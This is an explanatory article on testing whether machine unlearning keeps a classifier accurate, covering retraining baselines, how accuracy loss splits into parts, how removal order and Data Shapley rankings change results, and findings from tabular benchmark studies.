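# Testing whether data removal keeps a model accurate: removal order, repeated runs and reported spread

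## What is being tested when data are removed from a model?

Data removal, or machine unlearning, updates a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects chosen training points. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and its accuracy is the share of examples it labels correctly. Deleting an example from the database after training does not change the model, because the example has already influenced the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Removal methods adjust those parameters. Their designers usually promise that this takes less computation than retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. The claim about accuracy is harder to check than it seems, because "accuracy loss" can refer to several different comparisons.

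The best-known reason for removal is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a growing body of research on how that right might apply to data encoded in a model's weights. A model's owner may also choose to remove data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) mentions data that are poisoned (planted by an attacker), biased or outdated. The reason for removal matters for accuracy because people who leave a service mostly take good data with them, whereas corrupted data may have been lowering accuracy all along. In *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026), a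 study of fault-finding in electrical equipment, removing the readings of failed sensors restored accuracy that those readings had degraded.

The points removed so far form the forget set, and the remaining training points are the retained data. The obvious way to remove a forget set is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retained data, using the same learning procedure. This new model is the retraining baseline. Retraining a large model can take weeks, so researchers have developed other methods, but they still judge those methods against this baseline. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely language model researchers use the word "unlearning", allows many measures of closeness but requires that the comparison always be with retraining without the forget set.

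Removal is exact when the method gives the same distribution of models as retraining. It has to be a distribution because training uses random numbers, so two retrainings on identical data give slightly different models. Write $A$ for the learning procedure, $D$ for the full training data, $F$ for the forget set and $U$ for the removal method. Exact removal then requires

$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F),$$

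where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". For large models this is rarely attainable, according to *Position*, and most work settles for approximate removal, which only comes near the distribution of retrained models. A common way to state how near uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $S$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\big(\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] - \delta\big) \le \Pr[\text{updated} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta.$$

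Such a certificate mainly guarantees privacy, and its guarantee of accuracy is rather weak. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so if retrained models misclassify 10% of test examples on average, the inequality allows updated models to misclassify up to 16.5%.

Requests can arrive in one batch or as a sequence. In a sequence the method starts each time from its own previous output. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, write this as a recursion, which with the points numbered from 1 is

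$$D_i = D_{i-1} \setminus \{z_i\}, \qquad h_i = U(h_{i-1}, D_{i-1}, z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the point removed at step $i$ and $h_i$ the model after it. Any error left in $h_{i-1}$ feeds into the calculation of $h_i$. For this reason *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats a guarantee for a single deletion as insufficient for a long run of them. The retraining baseline carries no such history: at step $i$ it is a fresh model trained on $D_i$.

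### Accuracy on which examples?

Test accuracy is accuracy on labelled examples not used in training. It estimates how well the model will do on new cases, and Cianfarani and Cohen call it the most common performance measure in evaluations of removal. It cannot show whether any data were removed, since a method that does nothing leaves test accuracy unchanged.

Accuracy on the forget set is easy to misread as a measure of removal. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) counts a lower value as better forgetting. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) contradicts this: under the formal definition, the updated model should label a removed example correctly if the retrained model does. Mercuri and colleagues point out that a retrained model often will, because the retained data may contain similar examples. Suppose the original model labels 99% of the forget set correctly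 and the retrained model 88%. The updated model should then also score 88%. A score of 40% would be far too low, and the unusual errors could even help an outsider identify the removed examples.

Forget-set accuracy is informative only when compared with the baseline's accuracy on the same data. Even a perfect match can be inconclusive. Mercuri and colleagues note that when the original, retrained and updated models all do well on the forget set, the comparison cannot show whether the data's influence was removed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) adds that information about the forget set can remain recoverable from a network's internal representations even when its outputs suggest successful forgetting.

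Accuracy on the retained data measures how well the model predicts points it is still supposed to have trained on. A drop is a sign that the update damaged more than it was meant to. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the model still works well, because a flexible model can fit its training points almost perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. Test accuracy is therefore the relevant measure of whether a model stays accurate in use, and all accuracies below are test accuracies.

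### Splitting the loss into three parts

Many removal methods need preparation. The developer has to train the model in a special way from the start, for instance with added noise or on separate pieces of the data, so that later removals are cheap or certifiable. A fair account of what removal costs therefore involves four models, here with invented accuracies:

| Model | Training data | Test accuracy (%) | Drop from the row above |
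|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | all data | 90.0 | |
| Modified learner | all data | 89.2 | 0.8 |
| Modified learner, retrained | retained data | 86.2 | 3.0 |
| Updated model | all data, then removal | 85.9 | 0.3 |

Let $a$ stand for test accuracy and $R$ for the retained data. The total loss is the sum of the steps between neighbouring rows:

$$a_{\text{std}}(D) - a_{\text{upd}} = \underbrace{[a_{\text{std}}(D) - a_{\text{mod}}(D)]}_{\text{upfront cost}} + \underbrace{[a_{\text{mod}}(D) - a_{\text{mod}}(R)]}_{\text{less data}} + \underbrace{[a_{\text{mod}}(R) - a_{\text{upd}}]}_{\text{removal error}}$$

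The upfront loss, 0.8 points, comes from using a learner built for removal, and it occurs even if no one ever requests a removal. The loss from having less data, 3.0 points, would occur even with perfect retraining. It can be negative, as with the failed sensors. The removal error, 0.3 points, is the additional loss from the method falling short of retraining. This error is the accuracy gap, which is the test accuracy of the retraining baseline minus that of the updated model at the same step of the same removal sequence.

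Two researchers can correctly report different losses from the same experiment, one of 4.1 points and the other of 0.3. The larger figure compares the updated model with the best model available before anyone considered removal, and the smaller compares it with a retrained model. An engineer who compares the deployed model before and after the requests gets 3.3 points, which omits the accuracy lost upfront and attributes the effect of the missing data to the removal method.

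SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), a widely used design, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, often by majority vote. When someone asks for a data point to be removed, only the model whose shard held it needs retraining, and the result is exact. But each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which can lower accuracy even before anything is removed. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, measured this initial loss with three shards. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 95.27% for the standard learner and 94.63% for SISA, a loss of 0.64 points. The loss tends to grow with the number of shards. On Covertype, a table of forest measurements, Tavory and colleagues found that going from 5 shards to 200 lowered SISA's accuracy from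 71.99% to 70.60%, while the time to retrain one shard fell from 3.4 seconds to under 0.03.

Tavory and colleagues' design shows how much the parts of an accuracy loss can differ in size. It sorts similar inputs into bins, keeps only sums and counts of prediction errors for each bin, and removes a point by subtracting its contribution. After half of Covertype was removed at random, accuracy fell from 75.45% to 75.14%. All of that 0.31-point loss came from having less data. The removal error was exactly zero, because the predictions were identical to those of a model rebuilt from scratch. This before-and-after comparison leaves out a larger loss. On the same dataset, the design was 10.7 points less accurate than five-shard SISA, and almost all of that gap existed before any data were removed.

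*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) reports an experiment in which the ranking of two methods depends on whether they are judged by their accuracy or by how much accuracy they lose. The researchers trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits from 2,480 writers and processed 100 requests, each removing all the images of one randomly chosen writer. The standard model scored 88.4%, and exact retraining after the last request scored 88.3%, so removing the data barely affected accuracy. Differentially private training, the first method, adds enough noise at the start that no single writer's images can change the model much, and then makes no updates. It scored 76.6% both before and after the requests. CoSU, the researchers' own method, trains normally and responds to each request with a few noisy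 corrective steps. It started at 88.4% and, with five steps per request, averaged 81.0% over the sequence.

CoSU was more accurate than the private learner even at its worst request, when its accuracy was 77.4%. CoSU lost 7.4 points relative to the standard model, and the private learner lost 11.8. But relative to its own starting point, the private learner lost nothing, while CoSU still lost 7.4 points, so comparing only each model's accuracy before and after removal would have favored the less accurate model.

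The same paper also shows why the baseline should be stated when testing a sequence of removals. Benarroch and colleagues certify CoSU against a run that never included the current writer's data but carried out all earlier removals as they actually happened. This is a sensible test of privacy when people leave independently of one another, but it would hide most of the accuracy loss because the reference run has been through the same noisy updates. CoSU's 81.0% accuracy would be compared with a similar figure instead of the 88.3% from full retraining.

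### A wrinkle in the split

The terms of the identity always add up to the same total, but the split between the loss from switching to the modified learner and the loss from having less data depends on which change comes first. The table switches learners first and removes data second. Suppose that a fifth model, the standard learner retrained on the retained data, reaches 87.5%. If data are removed first, the loss from less data is 2.5 points (90.0 minus 87.5) and the loss from switching learners is 1.3 (87.5 minus 86.2). The total is still 4.1 and the removal error still 0.3, but half a point has moved from the data loss to the learner loss. This happens whenever the modified learner loses more accuracy than the standard one when data are removed. SISA probably does. When Jasiorski and colleagues removed up to 30% of the training points at random, full retraining lost a negligible amount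 of accuracy while SISA declined steadily, which they attributed to the models trained on each shard becoming weaker.

Published measures differ in whether they include the accuracy lost by modifying the learner or only the error from removal. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, tested methods that add noise and used two retrained baselines. For test accuracy, they compared the updated model with one retrained without noise. In the running example that is 87.5 against 85.9, a difference of 1.6 points that combines the accuracy lost by modifying the learner with the removal error. For accuracy on the forget set, they used a baseline retrained with the same noise, which isolates the effect of the removal method. They also varied the noise with nothing removed, to measure the accuracy lost to noise alone. Before trying any removal method,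 they retrained on many different sets of retained data to measure the effect of the deletions themselves. Few evaluations are as thorough, and a reader given a single "accuracy loss" has to work out which two models it compares.

The accuracies in the table depend on which removals the experimenter tried, as well as on the method. The set effect is the change in accuracy due to which points are missing, and it occurs even under perfect retraining. The path effect is the change in the final model due to the order in which the same points were removed. Cianfarani and Cohen observe that researchers often test methods on uniformly random forget sets, though real requests are unlikely to be random. The experimenter must also choose the order of removal, how many times to repeat the run, what to change between repeats, and how to report the spread of the results. Each of these choices can change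 the conclusion about whether the model stayed accurate.

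## Why can a sorted removal sequence cost more accuracy than a random one?

Suppose the model's owner retrains from scratch after every removal. The updated model is then the retraining baseline itself, so the accuracy gap is zero, and any accuracy the model loses is a set effect, caused by which points have been removed. The order of the requests still matters because, after 50 requests, a sorted order (one that follows a rule, such as class by class) and a random order have usually removed different points. A random order removes points from every part of the data at about the same rate, while many sorted orders remove all of one part before starting on the next. A model trained without any examples of some kind of case tends to do badly on it.

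Cianfarani and Cohen set out a learning problem simple enough to work through by hand. The data fall into $m$ groups (subpopulations), and all points in a group are identical. A fair coin flip decides each group's label, 0 or 1, and every point in the group has that label, so the data contain no labelling errors. Group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of future cases. The number of training points from group $i$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $Np_i$, where $N$ is the expected size of the training set.

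The best possible learner here memorises the label of every group in its training data and guesses on the rest. Nothing cleverer would help, since the coin flips are independent and the labels of the other groups carry no information about a missing one. The learner is always right on groups it has seen and right half the time on the others, so its expected error is

$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} p_i.$$

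A model trained on one point from a group is as accurate on that group as a model trained on a thousand. Removing points from a group therefore doesn't increase the error until the last one is gone, when the error rises by half the group's frequency.

### Ten groups of ten points

Take ten equally common groups with exactly ten training points each. Losing a whole group adds 5 percentage points to the error.

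If the removals go group by group, five groups have disappeared after 50 removals and the error is 25%. In a random order, a given group disappears that early only if all ten of its points are among the 50 removed. The probability of this is

$$\binom{50}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 0.0006,$$

and the expected error is half of that, about 0.03%. No single run has an error of 0.03%, though. About one run in 170 has lost a group and has an error of 5%, while the others have no error at all.

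A third sequence removes one point from each group in turn. After 90 removals every group still has one point left, so the error is still zero. Each removal after that adds 5 percentage points to the error. This order follows a rule as strictly as the group-by-group order, but it reduces accuracy less than a random order does.

| Points removed | Error, group by group (%) | Average error, random order (%) | Error, one from each group in turn (%) |
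|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 90 | 45 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 95 | 45 | 29.2 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All three curves meet at 100 removals, where no data remain and the learner guesses on everything.

Random removal lowers accuracy only slightly here because each group has ten copies of the same information. With 50 groups of two points each, removing a random half of the points would eliminate a given group with probability about 0.25, and the average error would be 12.4%. With 100 groups of one point each, every removal would eliminate a group, and the average error would be 25%, the same as in the group-by-group order. Random removal therefore preserves accuracy only to the extent that the data are redundant, and a model trained on a dataset with many rare cases can lose a good deal of accuracy even when the removal requests are random.

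Accuracy drops less abruptly on real data than in the table because real data differ from this model in two ways. Groups resemble one another, so a learner can often make a reasonable prediction for a group it has never seen. And one example is rarely enough to learn a group properly, so accuracy usually starts to fall before the group's last example is removed.

### A boundary that shifts gradually

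Class imbalance can lower accuracy long before any group has disappeared. For example, a classifier might use one measurement to separate two classes, A and B, with 10,000 training points from each. The measurement is normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in class A and 2 in class B.

A linear classifier in one dimension is a cut-off. When the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is the midpoint between their centres, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains. Here the midpoint is 1, and 15.9% of each class falls on the wrong side. If class A is more common in the training data, a borderline case is more likely to belong to A, so the learned cut-off moves towards B. With $\eta$ points from A for every point from B, the cut-off is at $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\eta$.

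Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, give the resulting error rate for each class. Leaving out a factor they add for the ratio of data points to features, the rates are

$$e_{\text{rare}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln \eta}{\Delta}\right), \qquad e_{\text{common}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{\ln \eta}{\Delta}\right),$$

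where $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations (2 in this example) and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Now let the removals take class B first, while the test data remain half A and half B:

| Removed from class B | Ratio $\eta$ | Error on B (%) | Error on A (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
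| 5,000 | 2 | 25.7 | 8.9 | 17.3 |
| 9,000 | 10 | 56.0 | 1.6 | 28.8 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 90.4 | 0.05 | 45.2 |

The first 5,000 removals lower accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, because the learner's gains on class A offset most of its losses on class B. By 9,000 removals the cut-off is 2.15, beyond the centre of class B, so the model misclassifies more than half of that class. Removing 9,000 points in random order would leave about 5,500 in each class, and the error would stay near 15.9%. The sorted order lowers accuracy because it changes the ratio between the classes. The 1,000 remaining B points are still enough to estimate where class B lies, and a learner set to treat the two classes as equally common would keep its cut-off near 1.

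The loss of accuracy also depends on the test data keeping the original mix of classes. Suppose the 9,000 people from class B who withdrew their data also stopped using the service, while the other 1,000 stayed, so that class B is outnumbered ten to one among new cases too. The same model, with its cut-off at 2.15, then misclassifies only 6.5% of new cases. An evaluator therefore has to decide which mix the deployed model will face, and after a class-by-class removal that decision can turn a large loss of accuracy into a gain. Real datasets have many features and less regular classes. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis varied both the amount and the distribution of the deleted data on six real datasets.

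### Removing points by estimated value

Points can also differ in how much they contribute individually. In *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, He, Yang and Chang (2025) trained a linear classifier on 35 synthetic points, some with deliberately wrong labels, and measured how performance changed when they left out one point at a time. Performance improved when they left out either of two points, got worse when they left out any of five others, and didn't change for most of the rest. Removing the helpful points first should therefore lower accuracy more than removing points in a random order, at least early on.

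Leaving out one point at a time is a poor guide when the data contain near-duplicates. In the ten-group example it gives every point a value of zero, since nine identical points remain. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a measure called Data Shapley to deal with this. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let $V(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the set $S$, and let $n$ be the number of training points. The Data Shapley value of point $i$ is

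$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Equivalently, suppose the training points are added one by one in a random order, and the model is retrained after each addition. Then $\phi_i$ is the average rise in accuracy when point $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders. In the ten-group example, only the first point added from each group raises accuracy, by 5 percentage points. Each of the group's ten points has a one in ten chance of being first, so every point is worth 0.5 percentage points.

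Calculating the values exactly would require training on every subset of the data, which is possible only for tiny datasets. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate them from a sample of random orders, and stop adding points in each order once accuracy is close to that of the full training set.

Ghorbani and Zou used these values to draw what are now called removal curves. The experimenter removes points in order of value, trains a new model each time, and plots test accuracy against the number of points removed. They did this with the medical records of 1,000 people from UK Biobank, a large health database, for predicting breast cancer and again for skin cancer. Accuracy fell when they removed the most valuable records first and rose when they removed the least valuable first. Bad data are a likely reason for the rise, because in separate tests, deliberately mislabelled examples were among those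 with the lowest values.

A point can have a high value and still be removed with little loss of accuracy. All 100 points in the ten-group example have the same value, so the group-by-group order, the random order and the one-from-each order can all count as "most valuable first", depending on how the experimenter breaks ties. If ten points remain, accuracy is 55% when they all come from one group and 100% when they come from ten different groups, even though their values add up to 5 percentage points in both cases.

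Cianfarani and Cohen give an even smaller example with three training points, each with a value of 1/6. One point comes from a group with frequency 1/3 and the other two come from a group with frequency 2/3. Removing the point from the rarer group lowers accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while removing either of the others does not lower it. When ties are broken at random, the first removal lowers accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average, a third of the worst case.

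Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace a practical failure to the same cause in data selection, where the aim is to choose a limited number of training points to keep. Keeping the most valuable points is the same as removing the least valuable first. A single number per point cannot show which points cover the same part of the data, so a ranking by value may keep many near-duplicates, or points from only one class. Experiments in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) fit this explanation. Data Shapley did much worse on clean datasets than on noisy versions of them, and could be no better than choosing at random. It seems to work best where some points are plainly bad, as in a dataset with many wrong labels. On clean data, removing points by value may therefore not be a severe test of accuracy.

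### Random against selective removal on Gaussians

*Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) compares random and selective removal mathematically, but with the opposite aim. The goal is to erase the influence of a whole unwanted distribution, such as all the posts from one source, with as few deletions as possible, so a large effect per deletion is a success.

The synthetic test uses 1,000 unwanted points drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and 1,000 wanted points drawn from one centred on 0.5, both with standard deviation 1. It deletes some of the unwanted points, fits a normal distribution to all remaining points, and measures the fitted distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unwanted distribution. For normal distributions with standard deviation 1, this is half the squared difference between their centres. Random removal gives each unwanted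 point an equal chance of being deleted. Selective removal deletes the unwanted points farthest from the average of the wanted points.

The target was half the divergence that deleting all the unwanted points would achieve. Random removal had to delete 65% of them to reach it, while selective removal had to delete only 18%, because extreme points shift an average the most. With nothing deleted, the fitted centre is at about 0.25, and deleting either 650 unwanted points at random or the 180 most distant ones moves it to about 0.37. When Allouah and colleagues moved the two distributions far apart, the advantage shrank, with selective removal needing 50% and random removal 65%. Nearly every unwanted point was then far from the wanted ones, so it mattered less which were deleted first.

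Their theorems describe the same advantage by bounding how far the fitted distribution can remain from the wanted one. Under random removal, and with enough wanted data, the bound shrinks with the square of the fraction of unwanted points that remain. Under selective removal, it shrinks roughly with the fourth power, provided that the two distributions are similar and many points have been removed. With half the unwanted points left, the factor is 1/4 for random removal and 1/16 for selective removal, ignoring constants.

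None of this measures accuracy directly, and a fit that moves towards the wanted distribution may well predict wanted cases better. But if the "unwanted" points came from customers who have withdrawn their data and still use the service, the 180 selective deletions would distort the model's fit for those customers about as much as 650 random ones.

### Why one removal fraction is not enough

Allouah and colleagues also tested selective removal on photographs, retraining a network on CIFAR-10 after deleting some of its cat pictures. Small deletions did not substantially affect accuracy on cats, whichever pictures were removed. Deleting 50% of the cat pictures by the best selective rule halved that accuracy, while random deletion had to remove 80% to halve it. If they had stopped at 30%, they would have found that the choice of pictures hardly mattered.

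The ranking of two orders can also reverse along the way. Return to the memorising learner, and give it one large group with 60 points and 60% of future cases, plus four small groups with 10 points and 10% each. One sequence removes the large group first and the other removes the small groups first:

| Points removed | Error, large group first (%) | Error, small groups first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
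| 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 90 | 45 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |

At 50 removals, the large-group-first order appears harmless, while the other order appears to reduce accuracy. From 60 removals until the data run out, the large-group-first order is the worse of the two. Reporting only the result at 50, or only the result at 60, would be accurate for that fraction but would mislead readers about the rest.

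Some researchers summarise the whole curve by the area under it, as in the removal experiments of *Data valuation* (2023). This is equivalent to averaging accuracy over all the removals. It distinguishes the three orders in the ten-group example, where the average error over the 100 steps is 23% for group by group, 4.6% for random order and 2.75% for one from each group in turn. But the two orders in the last table have the same average error, 15.5%. Only the full curves show that an owner who expects to lose at most half of the data should prefer the large-group-first order, while one who expects to lose three quarters should prefer the other.

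## What happens on tabular benchmarks when the removal order changes?

Real tables show the same contrast between removals spread over all the data and removals that empty one part of it. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis ran an early systematic test with logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates the probability of each class. Three of their six datasets are tables: COVTYPE, a version of the Covertype forest data with 522,910 training records; HIGGS, with 9.9 million simulated particle collisions; and EPSILON, with 400,000 records from a machine-learning competition. The other three contain small images, which the classifier treats as rows of pixel values. One has handwritten 3s and 8s, one has all ten digits, and one has cats and ships.

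### Four rules for choosing the next point

For each removal, the experimenter chooses a class and then a point within it. A uniform rule draws the class at random each time, with equal probability for each class, while a targeted rule keeps to one class picked at the start. The point is either random or "informed". Informed removal takes the point with the largest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared feature values), so records with extreme values go first.

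The ideal informed rule would take whichever point hurts accuracy most, but finding that point means retraining once for every candidate at every step. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used the norm as a cheap substitute, partly because earlier work had found that removing large-norm points spoils the approximations behind some removal methods. They retrained from scratch after each amount of removal, so the results are set effects:

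| | Random point | Largest-norm point |
|---|---|---|
| Class drawn each time | Accuracy nearly intact with half the data gone | Also nearly intact, but lower |
| One class throughout | Large drop | Steepest drop |

Under the two uniform rules, accuracy fell noticeably only after more than 90% of the data had been removed. The data are redundant, as in the ten-group example, so a few points from each class are enough to separate the classes about as well as a linear model can. These rules choose the class uniformly, not the point, so they preserve accuracy this well only when the classes are of similar size. If one of two classes holds a quarter of the records, drawing from both equally often uses up the smaller one by the time half the data are gone.

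Under targeted, norm-ranked removal, much smaller deletions did damage. The table gives the share of the training data that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis had to remove, all of it from class 0, before the retrained model lost 1%, 5% and 10% of its accuracy:

| Dataset | 1% loss | 5% loss | 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVTYPE | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| HIGGS | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| EPSILON | 10% | 20% | 25% |
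| Digits 3 and 8 | 20% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Ten digits | 1% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Cats and ships | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |

The COVTYPE, HIGGS and 3-and-8 rows are sound. For the other three, the paper's counts of removed points don't all match its percentages.

HIGGS has two classes of similar size, so removing 10% of the data, all from one class, still leaves about four data points in that class for every five in the other. That imbalance is mild for such a large loss of accuracy. Norm ranking explains some of the loss, and overlap between the classes probably explains more. In the earlier example of two normally distributed classes, a two-to-one imbalance added 1.4 percentage points to the average error when the class centres were 2 standard deviations apart. With the centres only 0.7 standard deviations apart, the same imbalance adds 5.1 percentage points, because more cases lie near the cut-off when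 it moves. Handwritten 3s and 8s are much easier to tell apart than the HIGGS classes, and accuracy on them fell by 1% only after 20% of the data was removed.

### When a group is only more likely to leave

People who ask for erasure will rarely all come from one class, but some groups may ask more often than others. Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023) simulated this in *Delete My Account*, using four tables: the Adult census data (30,162 records, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000), California housing (20,640, predicting closeness to the ocean), a survey on contraception (1,473) and mammography results (830). They found no research on who actually uses the right to erasure, so they made up plausible biases. In one, people earning over $50,000 were twice as likely to leave as everyone else. In another, owners of the most expensive third of houses were three times as likely to leave as owners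 of the cheapest third.

After each deletion they trained four kinds of classifier from scratch. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a record by a vote among the most similar training records. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, while XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. A linear support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary. Because they retrained the classifiers instead of applying a removal method, these results are also set effects.

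A twofold bias changes the data far less than targeting does. Suppose a group holds a quarter of the records, and each of its records is twice as likely as any other record to be removed next. When a fraction $x$ of the other records remains, about $x^2$ of the group remains. After 20% of all records have been removed, the group's share has fallen from 25% to about 22%, whereas a targeted rule would have cut it to about 6%. The twofold bias reaches 6% only after 84% of the records have been removed.

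The results fit this arithmetic. Dam and colleagues measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds):

$$F_1 = 2\,\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Biasing removal by the target label lowered F1 more than random removal did. The difference was mostly negligible until about 20% of records had been removed, and it grew as more were removed. These changes are presented as curves, so their sizes are hard to state more exactly.

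The most harmful bias varied with the dataset and sometimes with the classifier. On Adult, all four classifiers did worse when married people were more likely to be removed, while removing people under 45 more often had little effect. On California housing, the bias by closeness to the ocean was the worst for three classifiers, especially at high removal percentages. For the support vector machine, the biases by longitude and latitude were worse at most percentages. For k-nearest neighbours and random forests, removing expensive houses more often gave a higher F1 than random removal. The worst removal rule for one classifier may therefore not be the worst for another.

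None of the biases had a clear effect on the two small tables. Dam and colleagues suspect that size is the reason, but accuracy measurements on small tables are also noisy. They tested the models on 30% of the records, which is only 249 for the full mammography data. Their description of the procedure also suggests that they deleted records before splitting the data into training and test sets. If so, the test set shrank along with the training set, to about 25 records after 90% were deleted, and one more mistake would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points. The mix of test cases would also have shifted, which could hide some of the harm to the group whose records were deleted.

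### How much depends on the draw

Targeted removal requires choosing which class to target. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis chose the class at random in two runs. The choice made little difference on five datasets, but on HIGGS, accuracy fell faster when they targeted class 1.

They attribute this to how the dataset treats missing values, since records with missing features belong disproportionately to class 1. A filled-in value can then serve as a clue to the class, and the model loses that clue when those records are removed. If so, the steeper drop comes from how the table was prepared and has little to do with particle physics. The HIGGS row in the table above comes from class 0, so it does not show the worst case.

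Two runs are a weak check for such differences. If each run draws one of two classes at random, there is a 50% chance that both draw the same class and miss an asymmetry like the one in HIGGS. On the digit data, two runs cover at most two of the ten classes. For the five binary datasets, running each class once would have tested both classes without adding runs.

The HIGGS artefact also undermined Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's proposed rule for deciding when to retrain. An owner who hasn't retrained can't know how far the updated model's accuracy on the removed points differs from the baseline's, so the rule estimates this difference as a fixed multiple of the test accuracy lost so far. The multiple is measured in advance on a simulated deletion. Under targeted removal of random points, the difference and the lost test accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.88 on five datasets but only 0.48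 on HIGGS.

Dam and colleagues selected records for deletion in two ways. In their random mode, they drew a new set for each percentage, so a record deleted at 30% could be back in the data at 40%. In their incremental mode, they left out everything deleted at 30% and deleted more records to reach 40%. Only the incremental curve follows a removal sequence that an actual owner could experience. The random curve joins results from unrelated forget sets, so a rise from one percentage to the next may only mean that the second draw was luckier.

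Incremental mode didn't show the clearer downward trend they expected, and there was little reason to expect one. At any given percentage, both modes remove a uniformly random set of that size, so their average results must agree, and a difference between two single curves is chance. One result from biased removal is harder to explain. When married people were more likely to be removed, incremental removal did only slight harm at high percentages, while fresh draws did a lot. If every draw used the same weights, nesting the deletions should not have changed which people tended to be missing. The difference must come from chance or from how the program applied the weights.

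Repeated runs would have helped to tell these apart, but Dam and colleagues don't describe averaging over any. They fixed the random seed to keep conditions comparable and tried one other seed for the marital-status bias, which gave a similar average but quite different fluctuations. They also smoothed some curves across neighbouring percentages, which makes a trend easier to see but doesn't show how much it would change with another set of draws.

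### Updating a linear model after a hard removal

All the results so far come from retrained models. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also tested three approximate removal methods, which they call Fisher, Influence and DeltaGrad, at the deletion sizes in the table above.

Fisher and Influence both use a Newton step. This treats the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises) as a bowl, and jumps to where the bottom should be, judging by the slope and curvature at the current position. Let $w$ be the model's parameters, $L$ the average loss including a small penalty on large parameters, $H$ its matrix of second derivatives on the retained data $R$, and $m$ the number of points removed out of $n$. With the scaling that He and colleagues give for the second formula, and leaving out noise, the updates are

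$$\text{Fisher: } w' = w - H^{-1}\nabla L(w; R), \qquad \text{Influence: } w' = w + \frac{m}{n-m}\,H^{-1}\nabla L(w; F).$$

Fisher takes the slope $\nabla L$ from the retained data and Influence takes it from the forget set $F$. If training has converged fully, the two slopes balance:

$$(n-m)\,\nabla L(w;R) + m\,\nabla L(w;F) = 0.$$

Substituting this into either formula gives the other, so both methods take the same first step. Later steps differ because a Newton step lands slightly off the true minimum. The slope on the retained data reflects that error, so Fisher's next step partly corrects it. Influence uses only the points being removed, so it carries the error forward. Influence is faster, however, because the forget set is usually much smaller than the retained data.

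DeltaGrad instead stores the parameters and the gradient at every step of the original training. After a removal, it repeats those steps without the removed points, estimating most of the new gradients from the stored ones and computing the others exactly at regular intervals.

All three methods add noise to hide traces of the removed data. Influence adds a random term to the loss before training, so the optimiser can adapt to it. Fisher adds noise to the finished parameters, with more of it in directions where the loss is flat. DeltaGrad adds the same amount in every direction.

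Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared accuracy using a symmetric percentage error. If the noise-free retrained model has accuracy $a$ and the updated model has accuracy $b$, the error is $100\,|a-b|/(a+b)$, about half the usual relative difference. For example, an error of 1.2% could mean that the updated model has 87.9% accuracy and the retrained model has 90%.

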